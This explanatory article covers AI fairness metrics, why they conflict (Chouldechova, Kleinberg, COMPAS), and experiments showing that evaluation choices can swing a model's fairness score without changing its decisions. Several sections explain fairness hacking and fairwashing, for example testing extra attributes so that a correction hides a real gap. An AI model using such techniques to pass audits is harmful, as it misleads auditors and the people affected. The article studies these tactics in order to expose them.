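# How AI ethics and fairness tools can be adjusted to show compliance without changing outcomes

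## What AI ethics tools measure and which settings their users choose

AI ethics tools are software libraries, checklists, impact assessments, documentation templates and audit procedures meant to help people build or judge AI systems ethically. Several of the best-known libraries appeared in 2018, after journalists and researchers reported racial bias in software that predicts reoffending and high error rates for darker-skinned women in face analysis. Many of the tools produce a number or a verdict, such as a ratio between two groups, a green bar on a chart or a completed form. The people who run a tool choose much of what goes into that result, and they often work for the organisation whose system they are examining. A different choice can turn a bad result into a good one even though the system still makes the same decisions about the same people.

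### Kinds of tool

*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), an analysis of 27 AI ethics toolkits, describes a toolkit as a curated collection of tools and materials. These range from program code to case studies and instructions for group activities. Fairness libraries are the most technical kind. A user loads a system's decisions and data about the people they affect, and the library calculates fairness metrics, which are numbers that compare how the system treats different groups.

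Three libraries recur in the research: AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and Aequitas. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) presented IBM's library, which had 71 metrics and nine algorithms for reducing bias. Bellamy and colleagues included so many metrics because they thought no single one suits every context. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) reports that IBM advises using the library only for problems of allocation or risk assessment in which the protected attributes (characteristics such as race, sex or age) are well defined. Fairlearn began at Microsoft in 2018 and has had independent governance since 2021. In *Fairlearn* (2023), its maintainers Weerts, Dudík and colleagues write that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system or guarantee its fairness, and they keep legal terms out of the documentation. Aequitas, from the University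 of Chicago, has a web page for people who do not program. In *Aequitas* (2018), Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues intended it for data scientists to audit their own models while choosing among them, and for policymakers to audit a system again before accepting it and periodically afterwards.

The other kinds of tool rely more on writing than on calculation. A checklist is a set of questions that a team answers during development. An impact assessment is a longer document, usually written before deployment, that describes whom a system might harm and what the organisation will do about it. A model card is a short document that gives a model's intended uses and measured performance, ideally for each group, and a datasheet is the equivalent for a dataset. An outside audit is an examination of the system by someone other than the developer. These kinds overlap, since a number from a fairness library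 can appear in a model card, and an outside auditor may calculate the same number from data the company supplied.

Checklists also have settings, since someone decides which system is in scope, who answers the questions, and how much evidence is enough to tick a box. But the effect of a setting is easiest to follow in tools that calculate a result.

### What the metrics compare

Suppose an employer uses software to screen 100 men and 100 women for interviews and later learns which of them were qualified. (Real employers seldom learn this about the people they turned away.) A positive is a prediction that the applicant is qualified, and everyone with a positive prediction gets an interview.

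| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and advanced (true positives) | 40 | 32 |
| Unqualified but advanced (false positives) | 10 | 8 |
| Qualified but rejected (false negatives) | 10 | 18 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives) | 40 | 42 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so the ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. Demographic parity means equal selection rates, so this tool falls short of it by ten percentage points.

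Equalized odds takes qualification into account by requiring the groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Neither rate is equal here. The true positive rate is 80% for men and 64% for women, because 40 of the 50 qualified men advanced and only 32 of the 50 qualified women did. The false positive rate is 20% for men and 16% for women, because 10 of the 50 unqualified men and 8 of the 50 unqualified women advanced.

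Predictive parity runs in the other direction, from the prediction to the truth. It holds when a positive prediction is correct equally often in every group. Of the 50 men who advanced 40 were qualified, and of the 40 women 32 were. Both shares are 80%, and the tool passes perfectly. One screening of 200 people thus satisfies one well-known criterion and violates two others. (In this table the employer could in principle have satisfied all three; where the groups differ in how many are qualified, mathematics usually rules that out.)

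The impact ratio is prominent because of US employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, adopted guidelines on employee selection jointly with other agencies. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 1978). The impact ratio for women in the table is exactly 0.80. If one fewer woman had advanced, it would have been 0.78, which is below the threshold.

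In the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines, the agencies describe the four-fifths rule as a "rule of thumb" for keeping their attention on serious discrepancies, not as a definition of discrimination, and they give examples that depart from it in both directions. If an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, but the numbers are too small to support a finding. Suppose instead that a bar on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people nationwide and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94, well above four-fifths. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies would find adverse impact. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the rule, as *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen,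 2022) explains. An employer can also defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing business necessity.

The guidelines may not last much longer. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on June 9 that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the civil rights statute. An employment lawyer told SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, that the guidelines were still in the federal code and that private plaintiffs could still sue. The EEOC then moved to rescind its own version. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, and that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

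The regulation's 80% figure also appears in fairness software, where it could remain even if the regulation changes. Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven fairness toolkits and found that all except Fairlearn suggest it as a threshold. The documentation for one toolkit, Audit-AI, wrongly describes it as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC".

### One evaluation, setting by setting

The employer in the example now wants to report on the fairness of its screening software. It has at least seven things to settle.

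The first setting is the metric, and a user who follows published advice on choosing one can get either a pass or a fail. Saleiro and colleagues recommend watching false positives where an intervention is expensive or could hurt people, and false negatives where it mainly helps them. They count a metric as fair when the ratio between a group and the reference group lies between 0.8 and 1.25. An employer who thinks of interviews as an expense would look at the share of advanced applicants who were unqualified (20% for both sexes, a ratio of 1) and at the false positive rate (16% for women and 20% for men, a ratio of 0.8), and both would pass. An employer who thinks of an interview as an opportunity would look at the share of rejected applicants who were qualified (30% for women and 20% for men, a ratio of 1.5) and at the share of qualified applicants whom the software rejected (36% and 20%,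 a ratio of 1.8), and both would fail. A metric's formula can also hide differences between groups. Bellamy and colleagues define "average odds difference" as the mean of two gaps, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. If women's true positive rate were ten points lower than men's and their false positive rate ten points higher, the gaps would average to zero, even though equalized odds requires both rates to be the same for women and men.

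Next the employer picks the protected attribute, such as sex, race, age or disability. A tool that looks fair on one attribute may not look fair on another. Users of AI Fairness 360 also specify which values of an attribute count as privileged, so someone working with age has to choose a cutoff between younger and older people.

An analyst can remove a warning by merging groups or leaving one out. In the agencies' worked example, employers hire 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Only the American Indian rate is less than four-fifths of the white rate, with a ratio of 0.75. If an analyst combines equal numbers of American Indian and Black applicants into one category, the combined rate is 48% and the ratio is 0.8, which doesn't trigger a warning. Leaving a group out can have the same effect. The guidelines allow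 this for small groups, because they call for impact calculations only for groups that make up at least about 2% of the labour force, the applicants or the workforce.

The agencies also saw no duty to compare subgroups such as Black women and white women, reasoning that a neutral procedure without impact on either sex or any race is unlikely to have an impact on a subgroup. Such an impact is still possible. If 50 people from each of four subgroups apply, and 20 white men, 30 white women, 30 Black men and 20 Black women advance, the selection rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, but Black women advance at two-thirds the rate of white women.

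The choice of reference group also affects the result. The four-fifths rule compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate, but Watkins and colleagues point out that the version most common in computer science compares it with the majority group's rate. If 50% of the majority group advances, along with 60% of one minority group and 42% of another, the last group's ratio is 0.70 when compared with the highest rate and 0.84 when compared with the majority's.

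Choosing evaluation data means choosing which people, period and stage of the process to measure, and which record to treat as the truth. Someone testing whether a Brooklyn fire service hires too few women could compare its staff with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Watkins and colleagues note that some lawsuits have failed because the plaintiffs chose too broad a population. Under the agencies' guidance, the calculation leaves out applicants who withdraw. The stage matters because the agencies look first at the whole selection process and, if that shows no adverse impact, ordinarily leave its parts alone. If the software had advanced 50 men and 30 women, a ratio of 0.6, and the interviewers had then hired 20 of the men and 18 of the women, the whole process would score 0.9. The label "qualified" in the table also depends on what somebody recorded. An article from the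 software company Posit gives the example of an employer who counts anyone who survived probation as a success, a record that also reflects whom managers were inclined to keep.

The decision threshold is the score above which the software advances an applicant. A low threshold tends to pull ratios of selection rates toward 1, as in the arrest-record example, because nearly everyone passes. Saleiro and colleagues based the threshold on capacity, so they would evaluate a clinic that could help 10% of its patients on the top-scoring 10%. But the ratios can be calculated at any threshold, so an evaluator can test at one while the employer uses another. Fairlearn also includes a function that finds a separate threshold for each group to satisfy a chosen fairness criterion.

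Users then choose the tolerance, the largest gap that still counts as fair. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) defines the region that the auditor regards as acceptable as all disparities from zero, which is exact parity, up to the tolerance. The gap between 50% and 40% is acceptable with a tolerance of ten percentage points but not with five. The result can also depend on whether the limit itself counts as fair. The women's ratio of exactly 0.8 passes under the formula that Saleiro and colleagues give for Aequitas, which includes 0.8 in the acceptable range. It fails the condition in an AI Fairness 360 tutorial that Watkins and colleagues quote, which requires the shortfall from 1 to be less than 0.2.

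Last, the employer decides which results to publish. The software may have calculated dozens, but the employer can truthfully announce that its tool is equally reliable for men and women, since 80% of those who advanced in each group were qualified. It can do so without mentioning the 18 qualified women it turned away. Four metrics, three groupings, two datasets, two thresholds and two tolerances give the employer 96 different evaluations of the same software to choose from.

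### Justified, unexamined and opportunistic choices

Somebody has to choose a setting, so one that favours its user is not evidence of bad faith. The favourable option can come into use in at least three ways.

Users of a fairness tool may have a good reason for choosing one metric over others. Saleiro and colleagues audited a model that predicted which people in a large US city would return to the criminal justice system within six months, so that the city could offer extra help to the 150 at highest risk. They set aside false positives because help does little harm to someone who did not need it, and false negative rates because only 150 of some 400,000 people would receive help. They concentrated on the false omission rate, which is the share of people not selected who did go on to return. By this metric, the model was fair between the sexes but not by race or age. The rate was 5.6% for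 African Americans and 3.5% for white people, and it was twice as high for people aged 18 to 25 as for the best-served age group. They also published the selection rates by race and age. A critic might doubt that everyone selected would experience the city's attention as help, but the audit's reasoning is published, so the critic can dispute it.

Other users adopt a tool's settings without weighing them. Watkins and colleagues mention a data scientist who looked for a recommended threshold in Fairlearn, found none, turned to AI Fairness 360, saw 80% there and used it. Nobody involved meant to deceive anyone. The design of the tools encourages such borrowing, perhaps unavoidably. Bellamy and colleagues found that early users of their web demonstration, even those familiar with AI, were overwhelmed when they had to choose a dataset, attributes and a metric. The team therefore reduced the choices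 and added a colour-coded range of values considered fair. Such a range helps beginners, but it also reflects a judgment about fairness that they are unlikely to re-examine.

An opportunistic user chooses the settings after seeing the results. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A fairness hacker tries different metrics, groups or evaluation data until an unfair system appears fair, and reports only that result. Meding and Hagendorff distinguish hacking within one metric, by adding or removing attributes such as age or race, from hacking between metrics, by searching for one that gives the desired answer. A critic can use the same methods to make a system look unfair.

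In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the risk score COMPAS rated Black people medium or high risk more often than white people. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Meding and Hagendorff call this arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but say they cannot assert that either side did it intentionally. Without evidence that either side searched through rival metrics, the case is better described as a dispute over two defensible metrics. The three situations differ in when and why the user fixed the setting, but the published ratio does not show this and will often look the same in all three.

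Fairness hacking misleads by not disclosing some numbers, though every number reported may be accurate. In fairwashing, a company misrepresents its system by giving an auditor or the public evidence of fairness that does not describe the software in use. For example, it may submit a different version for testing. Ethics washing need not involve numbers at all. An organisation misrepresents itself by using ethical statements, offices or tools to appear responsible while its practice stays the same.

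All three depend on a contrast between appearance and outcome, where changing outcomes means changing the decisions people receive. If the employer switches from reporting false negatives to reporting predictive parity, the same 40 women advance and the same 60 do not. If it lowers the threshold for women and ten more get interviews, outcomes have changed, though not necessarily for the better. If all ten are unqualified, the impact ratio would rise from 0.8 to 1, but the 18 qualified women who were rejected would still not get interviews. The employer could also reach a ratio of 1 by rejecting ten more men, which would not change the decision for any woman.

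## Why fairness metrics conflict, and the case for letting users choose

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the property the model predicts, such as being qualified, repaying a loan or reoffending. Men and women had the same base rate in the screening example, but base rates often differ between groups. When they do, every useful model fails at least one of the common fairness metrics.

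### Why no model passes every metric

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave a short proof that needs only the counts of right and wrong predictions. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them are qualified and (1−p)N are not. With a true positive rate of TPR, the model advances TPR × pN qualified people. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of positive predictions that are correct, which is what predictive parity compares. For each correct positive prediction there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of false positives is TPR × pN × (1−PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1−p)N unqualified people gives the false positive rate, FPR:

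FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × TPR

The equation is true of any set of yes-or-no predictions, whether software or a person makes them. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, their false positive rates can differ only because of p/(1−p), the odds of being qualified. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for interviews, with base rates of 50% and 25%.

| | Group A | Group B |
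|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 250 |
| Qualified and advanced | 300 | 150 |
| Unqualified but advanced | 100 | 50 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |
| Selection rate | 40% | 20% |

The odds are 1 in group A and 1/3 in group B, so the false positive rate is three times as high in group A. The model satisfies predictive parity and has equal true positive rates. It fails equal false positive rates, and therefore equalized odds. It also fails demographic parity, with an impact ratio of 0.5.

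The employer cannot remove the conflict by tuning the model. To give group B a false positive rate of 20% while keeping its PPV at 75%, the model would have to advance 150 unqualified applicants and 450 qualified ones, but group B has only 250 qualified applicants. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 6.7% at the same PPV would mean advancing 100 of its qualified applicants instead of 300. Equal selection rates of 40% would require advancing 400 people from group B, of whom at most 250 could be qualified, so the PPV could not exceed 62.5%. Predictive parity and equalized odds can both hold only if no positive prediction is wrong, which makes both false positive rates zero, but the selection rates would still differ.

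Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that express a probability. One of its conditions is calibration within groups. For example, 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 should turn out to be positives, meaning that they have the predicted property. The others are balance conditions, which extend equalized odds to scores. Positives should have the same average score in both groups, and so should negatives.

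If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of positives in it. For example, ten people who score 0.7 add 7 to the total, and seven of them are positives. If negatives score x on average and positives score y, the average for the whole group is (1−p)x + py, where p is the group's base rate. Calibration makes this average equal to p, so x = [p/(1−p)] × (1−y). Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. With the base rates in the table, x must then equal both 1−y and (1−y)/3, which is possible only if prediction is perfect, with y equal to 1 and x equal to 0.

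Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. They do not recommend a metric. They point out that the trade-off applies to risk estimates in general, including a medical test for a disease that more women than men carry.

Demographic parity also conflicts with the other criteria. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) considers versions of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration that apply to the whole range of a score. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score satisfies any two of them. The paper also proves that passing a finite checklist of metrics never certifies fairness, even with equal base rates. Each metric compares an average between the groups, and groups can match on every average in the list but still differ in a way that another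 metric would detect. The paper counts any such difference as unfairness, which is a very broad definition, since groups may differ in ways that nobody would call unjust. But the theorem does show that lengthening the checklist can't settle whether a system is fair. Researchers studying educational and employment tests found the same conflict between criteria in the 1960s and 1970s and never resolved it.

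*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) defines a "total unfairness budget" for scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. The budget is the model's mean squared error times the difference between a group's share of the positives and its share of the negatives. The paper proves that miscalibration within groups and imbalance between them, suitably weighted, add up to this budget. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only move unfairness from one metric to another, while a more accurate model has a smaller budget.

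Their formula also shows a disparity missing from the table. If each applicant's score is the share of qualified people among everyone who received the same prediction, the gap in false positive rates accounts for only 23% of the budget. The other 77% comes from the rejected applicants, since a third of those in group A were qualified, compared with an eighth of those in group B. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the sum, however, so a small total does not guarantee small gaps.

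### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe sold its COMPAS scores to courts and prisons in the United States. The scores rate defendants from 1 to 10 using their criminal records and their answers to a questionnaire, which does not ask about race. In *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias, based on the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The percentages below come from counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. A positive prediction here means a medium or high risk score (5 or above), which is bad for the defendant.

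| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the error rates. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company defended itself with predictive parity, and the PPVs in the table are close. *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016) also checked individual scores. Among defendants who scored 7, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

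The imbalance remained when Chouldechova raised the threshold for higher risk, which some critics thought ProPublica had set too low. When ProPublica counted only the top category as high risk, it found that the false positive rate was three times as high for Black defendants.

With these base rates, COMPAS could not have had both equal PPVs and equal error rates, but the difference in base rates does not by itself account for the size of the gap in false positive rates. By the identity, the ratio between the two false positive rates, 1.9, is the product of three other ratios. The odds of a new arrest were 1.6 times as high for Black defendants and the true positive rate was 1.4 times as high, while their slightly better PPV lowered the ratio by contributing a factor of 0.85.

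The theorem still left the county with options. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often for both races. The share of correct predictions stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. A ten-point departure from predictive parity would therefore have equalized the errors. County officials said they had not changed how they used the scores.

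Both sides relied on arrest records. Police solve only a minority of crimes (46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in the FBI figures that Chouldechova cites), so many people who reoffend do not appear in the data. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that police may arrest Black people more often than white people for the same offence. If so, the difference in base rates, which makes the metrics conflict, would partly reflect policing. Nobody could tell from the scores whether this was the case, and Northpointe kept its formula secret.

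There is some reason to doubt that either side was fairness hacking. ProPublica printed the PPVs, which supported Northpointe's case, in the same tables as the error rates. Northpointe said it had designed the test to be equally accurate for both races, so it may well have chosen its preferred standard before the accusation.

### The case for flexibility

The metrics conflict partly because they are based on different moral claims. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) explains that demographic parity assumes groups are equally deserving of an outcome on average, regardless of their members' true status, such as whether they are qualified for a job. Equalized odds assumes this only among people with the same true status. Reasonable people hold each view, and the same person may hold one about jobs and the other about medicine.

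Weerts and colleagues compare three situations. An employer has few interviews to offer, and every candidate would benefit from one. A loan helps a borrower who can repay it and harms one who will default. A preventive treatment for a deadly disease has severe side effects, so it helps people who would fall ill and harms everyone else. Demographic parity is at least a plausible aim for the interviews, but it could be disastrous for the treatment. If the disease is twice as common in one group, treating both groups at the same rate means leaving people who would fall ill untreated or giving the side effects to people who would have stayed healthy.

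Equalized odds would not work as a universal rule either. If a lender's clerks are more lenient with men about repayment deadlines, women will have more late payments on record. Equalized odds and predictive parity both treat those records as accurate, while demographic parity does not use them. Weerts and colleagues stress that nobody can tell from the data alone why groups differ. A fairness library therefore cannot determine the right metric for its user.

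The appropriate metric for a given score may depend on how the score is used. Chouldechova notes that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, and there a false positive does the person little harm. In sentencing, it can add months to the time someone serves. If everyone rated medium or high risk were given an extra year, her formula implies that Black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who did not.

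A Wisconsin case in ProPublica's story shows how a score can move from one use to the other. After seeing Paul Zilly's COMPAS scores, a judge threw out a plea deal for a year in county jail and sentenced him to two years in state prison. Northpointe co-founder Tim Brennan later testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing. The judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have chosen that length without COMPAS.

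People without AI expertise don't settle on one metric either. In *I think this is fair* (2025), researchers asked a group of them to choose metrics for a credit-rating system. Of the 26 participants who focused on outcomes, only six used the same metric or combination of metrics for every characteristic they examined.

Requiring one metric by law might not stop people from adjusting tools to show compliance. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and Weerts and colleagues argue that fairness metrics are especially vulnerable to this.

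### Who should choose, and when

These are strong arguments for choosing the metric to suit the context, but not for leaving that choice to the developer. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) notes that data scientists, rather than the people affected, usually pick both the metric and the groups.

The choice of fairness metric can favour the developer even when the developer is honest. A court that buys a risk score wants a 7 to mean the same thing for every defendant, which calibration provides. A defendant who would never have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate, but the vendor sells to the court and may sincerely adopt the court's standard, on which its product does well. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro told ProPublica that one group then ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty". A dishonest developer can use fairness hacking between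 metrics, which Meding and Hagendorff describe as inverting the impossibility theorem. Researchers have carried out this kind of hacking on real data.

Letting critics choose any metric would create the opposite problem. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that, outside a few special cases, there are natural grounds for calling any set of risk scores biased, so a failure found by searching for a metric the system fails is weak evidence too.

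One compromise is to let developers choose the fairness metric but make them justify their choice before they know the results. Meding and Hagendorff recommend this and suggest grounding the choice in a theory of justice. They are less sure about publishing every metric, because the results will contradict one another, but say that anyone who does should explain why some of the results do not count. They also see a case for giving priority to the views of the people affected.

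Registering choices in advance would stop a developer from searching through results for a pass, provided that outsiders can verify the date, but the developer could still predict the results. An employer that knows the base rates are 50% and 25% can tell before testing that an accurate model will probably fail demographic parity. It can then write a respectable argument for predictive parity and register it early. COMPAS might have met a registration requirement too. If Northpointe did design the software for equal accuracy, it chose its standard in advance, and the false positive rates would have been just as unequal.

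The quality of the justification therefore matters more than its date. In a good justification, the developer would explain who is harmed by each kind of error in a particular use. The developer would have to write a new one when the use changed, because an argument for calibration in assigning treatment does not apply to sentencing. The affected people could also help write the justification. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), participants without AI training began with their own notions of fairness, in everyday language, and created criteria from them.

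Even a good justification won't convince everyone, so developers should also publish the numbers of true and false positives and negatives for each group. Anyone can calculate all the yes-or-no metrics in this section from those four counts. ProPublica released its data along with its counts, and Northpointe and Chouldechova both used that data to test standards other than the one ProPublica had emphasized.

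## Experiments that change the fairness score without changing the model

Two teams of researchers have shown how a dishonest developer could change a system's fairness score while keeping its predictions fixed, by evaluating the predictions differently. Meding and Hagendorff varied the attributes and the metrics. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, used one metric and varied the people and groups they applied it to.

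### Searching through attributes and metrics

Fairness hacking within one metric can work by chance alone. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people and an algorithm that was correct for 75% of them. They randomly assigned each person values for 1,000 binary attributes. The attributes were unrelated to the algorithm's mistakes, so by design it was not biased against anyone. But when the people were split into two groups by a single attribute, the groups' error rates usually differed.

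By a rough calculation, with about 50 people in each group and an error rate of 25%, the gap in error rates between the groups has a standard deviation of nearly nine percentage points. About 50 of the 1,000 attributes would then show a gap of more than 17 points, and the largest would be around 30. A critic could pick one of the attributes with a large gap and allege discrimination, while a defender could pick one with no gap.

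Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 attributes, a 5% level becomes 0.005%, and a gap in the simulation would have to exceed about 35 points to count as significant.

Meding and Hagendorff then used records of real people from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which come with AI Fairness 360. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict how much patients would use medical services. It was correct on 86.4% of the test data. The records contained 134 two-valued attributes, including race and whether the patient was widowed. The table gives the gaps by race in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals before and after a correction for 134 tests. The minus signs only reflect which group comes first in the subtraction.

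| Metric | Gap | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity (true positive rates) | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Demographic parity | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no gap. Before the correction, all three metrics point to a difference between the races. Afterwards only demographic parity does. (The paper's text describes the error rate as still significant, but the corrected interval in its own table includes zero.)

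The correction protects against false alarms, but it is little help against a company that wants to hide a real gap. Meding and Hagendorff point out that such a company, unlike a scientist who p-hacks, may well prefer an insignificant result. It therefore gains by testing more attributes and correcting for all of them. The equal opportunity interval only just excludes zero. If the company tested one extra attribute and corrected for two tests, the interval would run from about −25.5 to 1.3 and so include zero. For the error rate interval to include zero, the company would need about 70 attributes. The gap in true positive rates would still be 12.1 points, and the model would make the same predictions about the same patients. An auditor who set out to examine race has no reason to correct for 133 attributes that were not part of the audit.

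To test hacking between metrics, Meding and Hagendorff returned to simulated data and kept a single random attribute. When the algorithm was equally accurate for both groups, none of 12 metrics showed a significant difference. They then made it 70 percentage points less accurate for one group. Most of the metrics reflected this change, but base rates, demographic parity and average odds did not. Base rates describe people's true outcomes, which the algorithm's mistakes cannot affect. Demographic parity does not measure whether the right people are selected, and the two gaps combined in average odds can cancel each other out. Because the disparity was real and very large, correcting for multiple tests would not have exposed a developer who reported only these three metrics.

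In the medical data, 4 of the 12 metrics pointed to bias against white people and 8 to bias against Black people. For widowhood, 2 pointed to bias against widowed people and 10 to bias against people who were not widowed.

Treating the eight-to-four split as a vote would be a mistake, because several of the eight metrics may measure nearly the same thing. *Fair Enough* (2021) analysed 30 fairness metrics on seven datasets, sorted them into clusters of correlated metrics, and recommends using only one from each cluster. The split also counts the direction of each gap, however uncertain the gap is. With a correction for 12 metrics, the equal opportunity interval for race would run from about −29 to 5, which could favour either group. The split does show that a developer could truthfully cite a metric in support of either accusation. How much room a developer has to do this depends on the data.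 Meding and Hagendorff report that hacking within a metric was harder on Folktables, a newer collection of US census data.

### One model, 28 evaluations

Simson and colleagues needed only one metric. They adapted multiverse analysis, which psychologists introduced in 2016 after researchers had failed to reproduce many published findings in the field. An analyst of data makes dozens of small decisions that someone else could reasonably have made differently, and a multiverse analysis shows how much the result depends on them.

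The analyst lists the decisions, including those that people usually make out of habit, such as sorting ages into bands, and writes down the plausible options for each. Every combination of options is a "universe", and the analyst repeats the whole analysis in each one. This produces a distribution of results instead of a single number. Simson and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation came from each decision and each combination of decisions, then examined the most influential ones in detail.

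They tried this on a model that predicts whether people have public health insurance, using US census data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000. The protected attribute was race. The fairness metric was Fairlearn's equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps between racial groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1.

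The team first varied how they built the model, through nine decisions:

- whether to leave out race, sex, both or neither as inputs (4 options)
- which racial groups to drop from the training data, if any (5)
- whether to rescale numerical variables (2)
- how to band ages (4) and incomes (4)
- how to encode categories as numbers (2)
- which type of model to train (4)
- how to divide the data between training and testing (4)
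- which cutoff to apply to the model's scores (3)

These combine to give 61,440 designs. Their fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1 and were only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.19). However, choosing a different design can also change the predictions people receive, so this is not an example of improving the score alone.

For that, Simson and colleagues froze each model along with its predictions and varied only the evaluation. They made three decisions. They could compare every racial group separately, or compare white people with everyone else combined. If the design had dropped some groups from the training data, they could drop those groups from the test data too, or keep them. And they could use the full test data or one of six subsets: the largest geographical area, the area with the highest share of white people, Los Angeles, San Francisco, people with no military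 background, or US citizens. This makes 2 × 2 × 7, or 28, evaluations. (A fifth of the models had trained on every group. For them the decision about dropping groups makes no difference, so they had 14 distinct evaluations.)

For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.80%, the scores covered the full range, so the same model was perfectly fair by one evaluation and as unfair as possible by another. Simson and colleagues examined one model with a typical amount of variation. It scored 0.638 when they compared all the groups separately on the full test data, and 0 in its most favourable evaluation. A second model, chosen for its high variation, went from 1 to 0.

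None of this requires much computing, because once a model's predictions are saved, anyone can rerun the evaluation without retraining the model. That makes it as easy to search for the best score as to produce an honest multiverse of evaluations.

### Small groups and the largest gap

Part of the spread arises because Fairlearn takes the largest gap between any pair of groups when there are more than two. The census data have nine racial categories, which form 36 pairs. The smallest category makes up 0.01% of the training data, and the two smallest together make up 0.33%.

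A test set of 40,000 people with the same composition would include about four from the smallest category. If two of them have public insurance, the group's true positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and changing one person's prediction moves it by 50 percentage points. If the model misses both, the score for the whole system is at least as high as the true positive rate of the best-served group. A subset such as San Francisco might include one person from the category or none.

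This probably explains most of the scores of exactly 1, which require one group to have a rate of 0% and another a rate of 100%. That is very unlikely in groups of thousands, but it can easily happen when each group has only one or two people. An exact 0 is also somewhat suspicious, because two rates calculated from large groups are almost never exactly equal. It is more likely in a small subset, or when a model gives nearly everyone the same prediction.

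Small groups may also have affected the results for the 61,440 designs. The most important decision there was how to divide the data between training and testing, which accounted for 37.5% of the variation in fairness scores. Its interaction with the cutoff accounted for another 31.3%. The division determines who is in the test data, so some of the apparent differences between models could come from a handful of people moving in or out. Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis five times with different random seeds and got similar results, but each repetition included the same tiny categories.

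*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) had already shown that the problem is general. The researchers simulated 5,000 people split into anywhere from 5 to 150 groups of equal size. They tested six ways of summarizing how much a model's performance differs between groups, including the one Fairlearn uses, the largest gap between any two groups. All six exaggerated the true differences on average, and the exaggeration grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. In one scenario, with 100 groups of 50 people and a model that is truly 80% accurate for every group, the highest and lowest measured accuracies would typically differ by more than 25 percentage points. Fairlearn did not report any uncertainty around such gaps when the paper was published.

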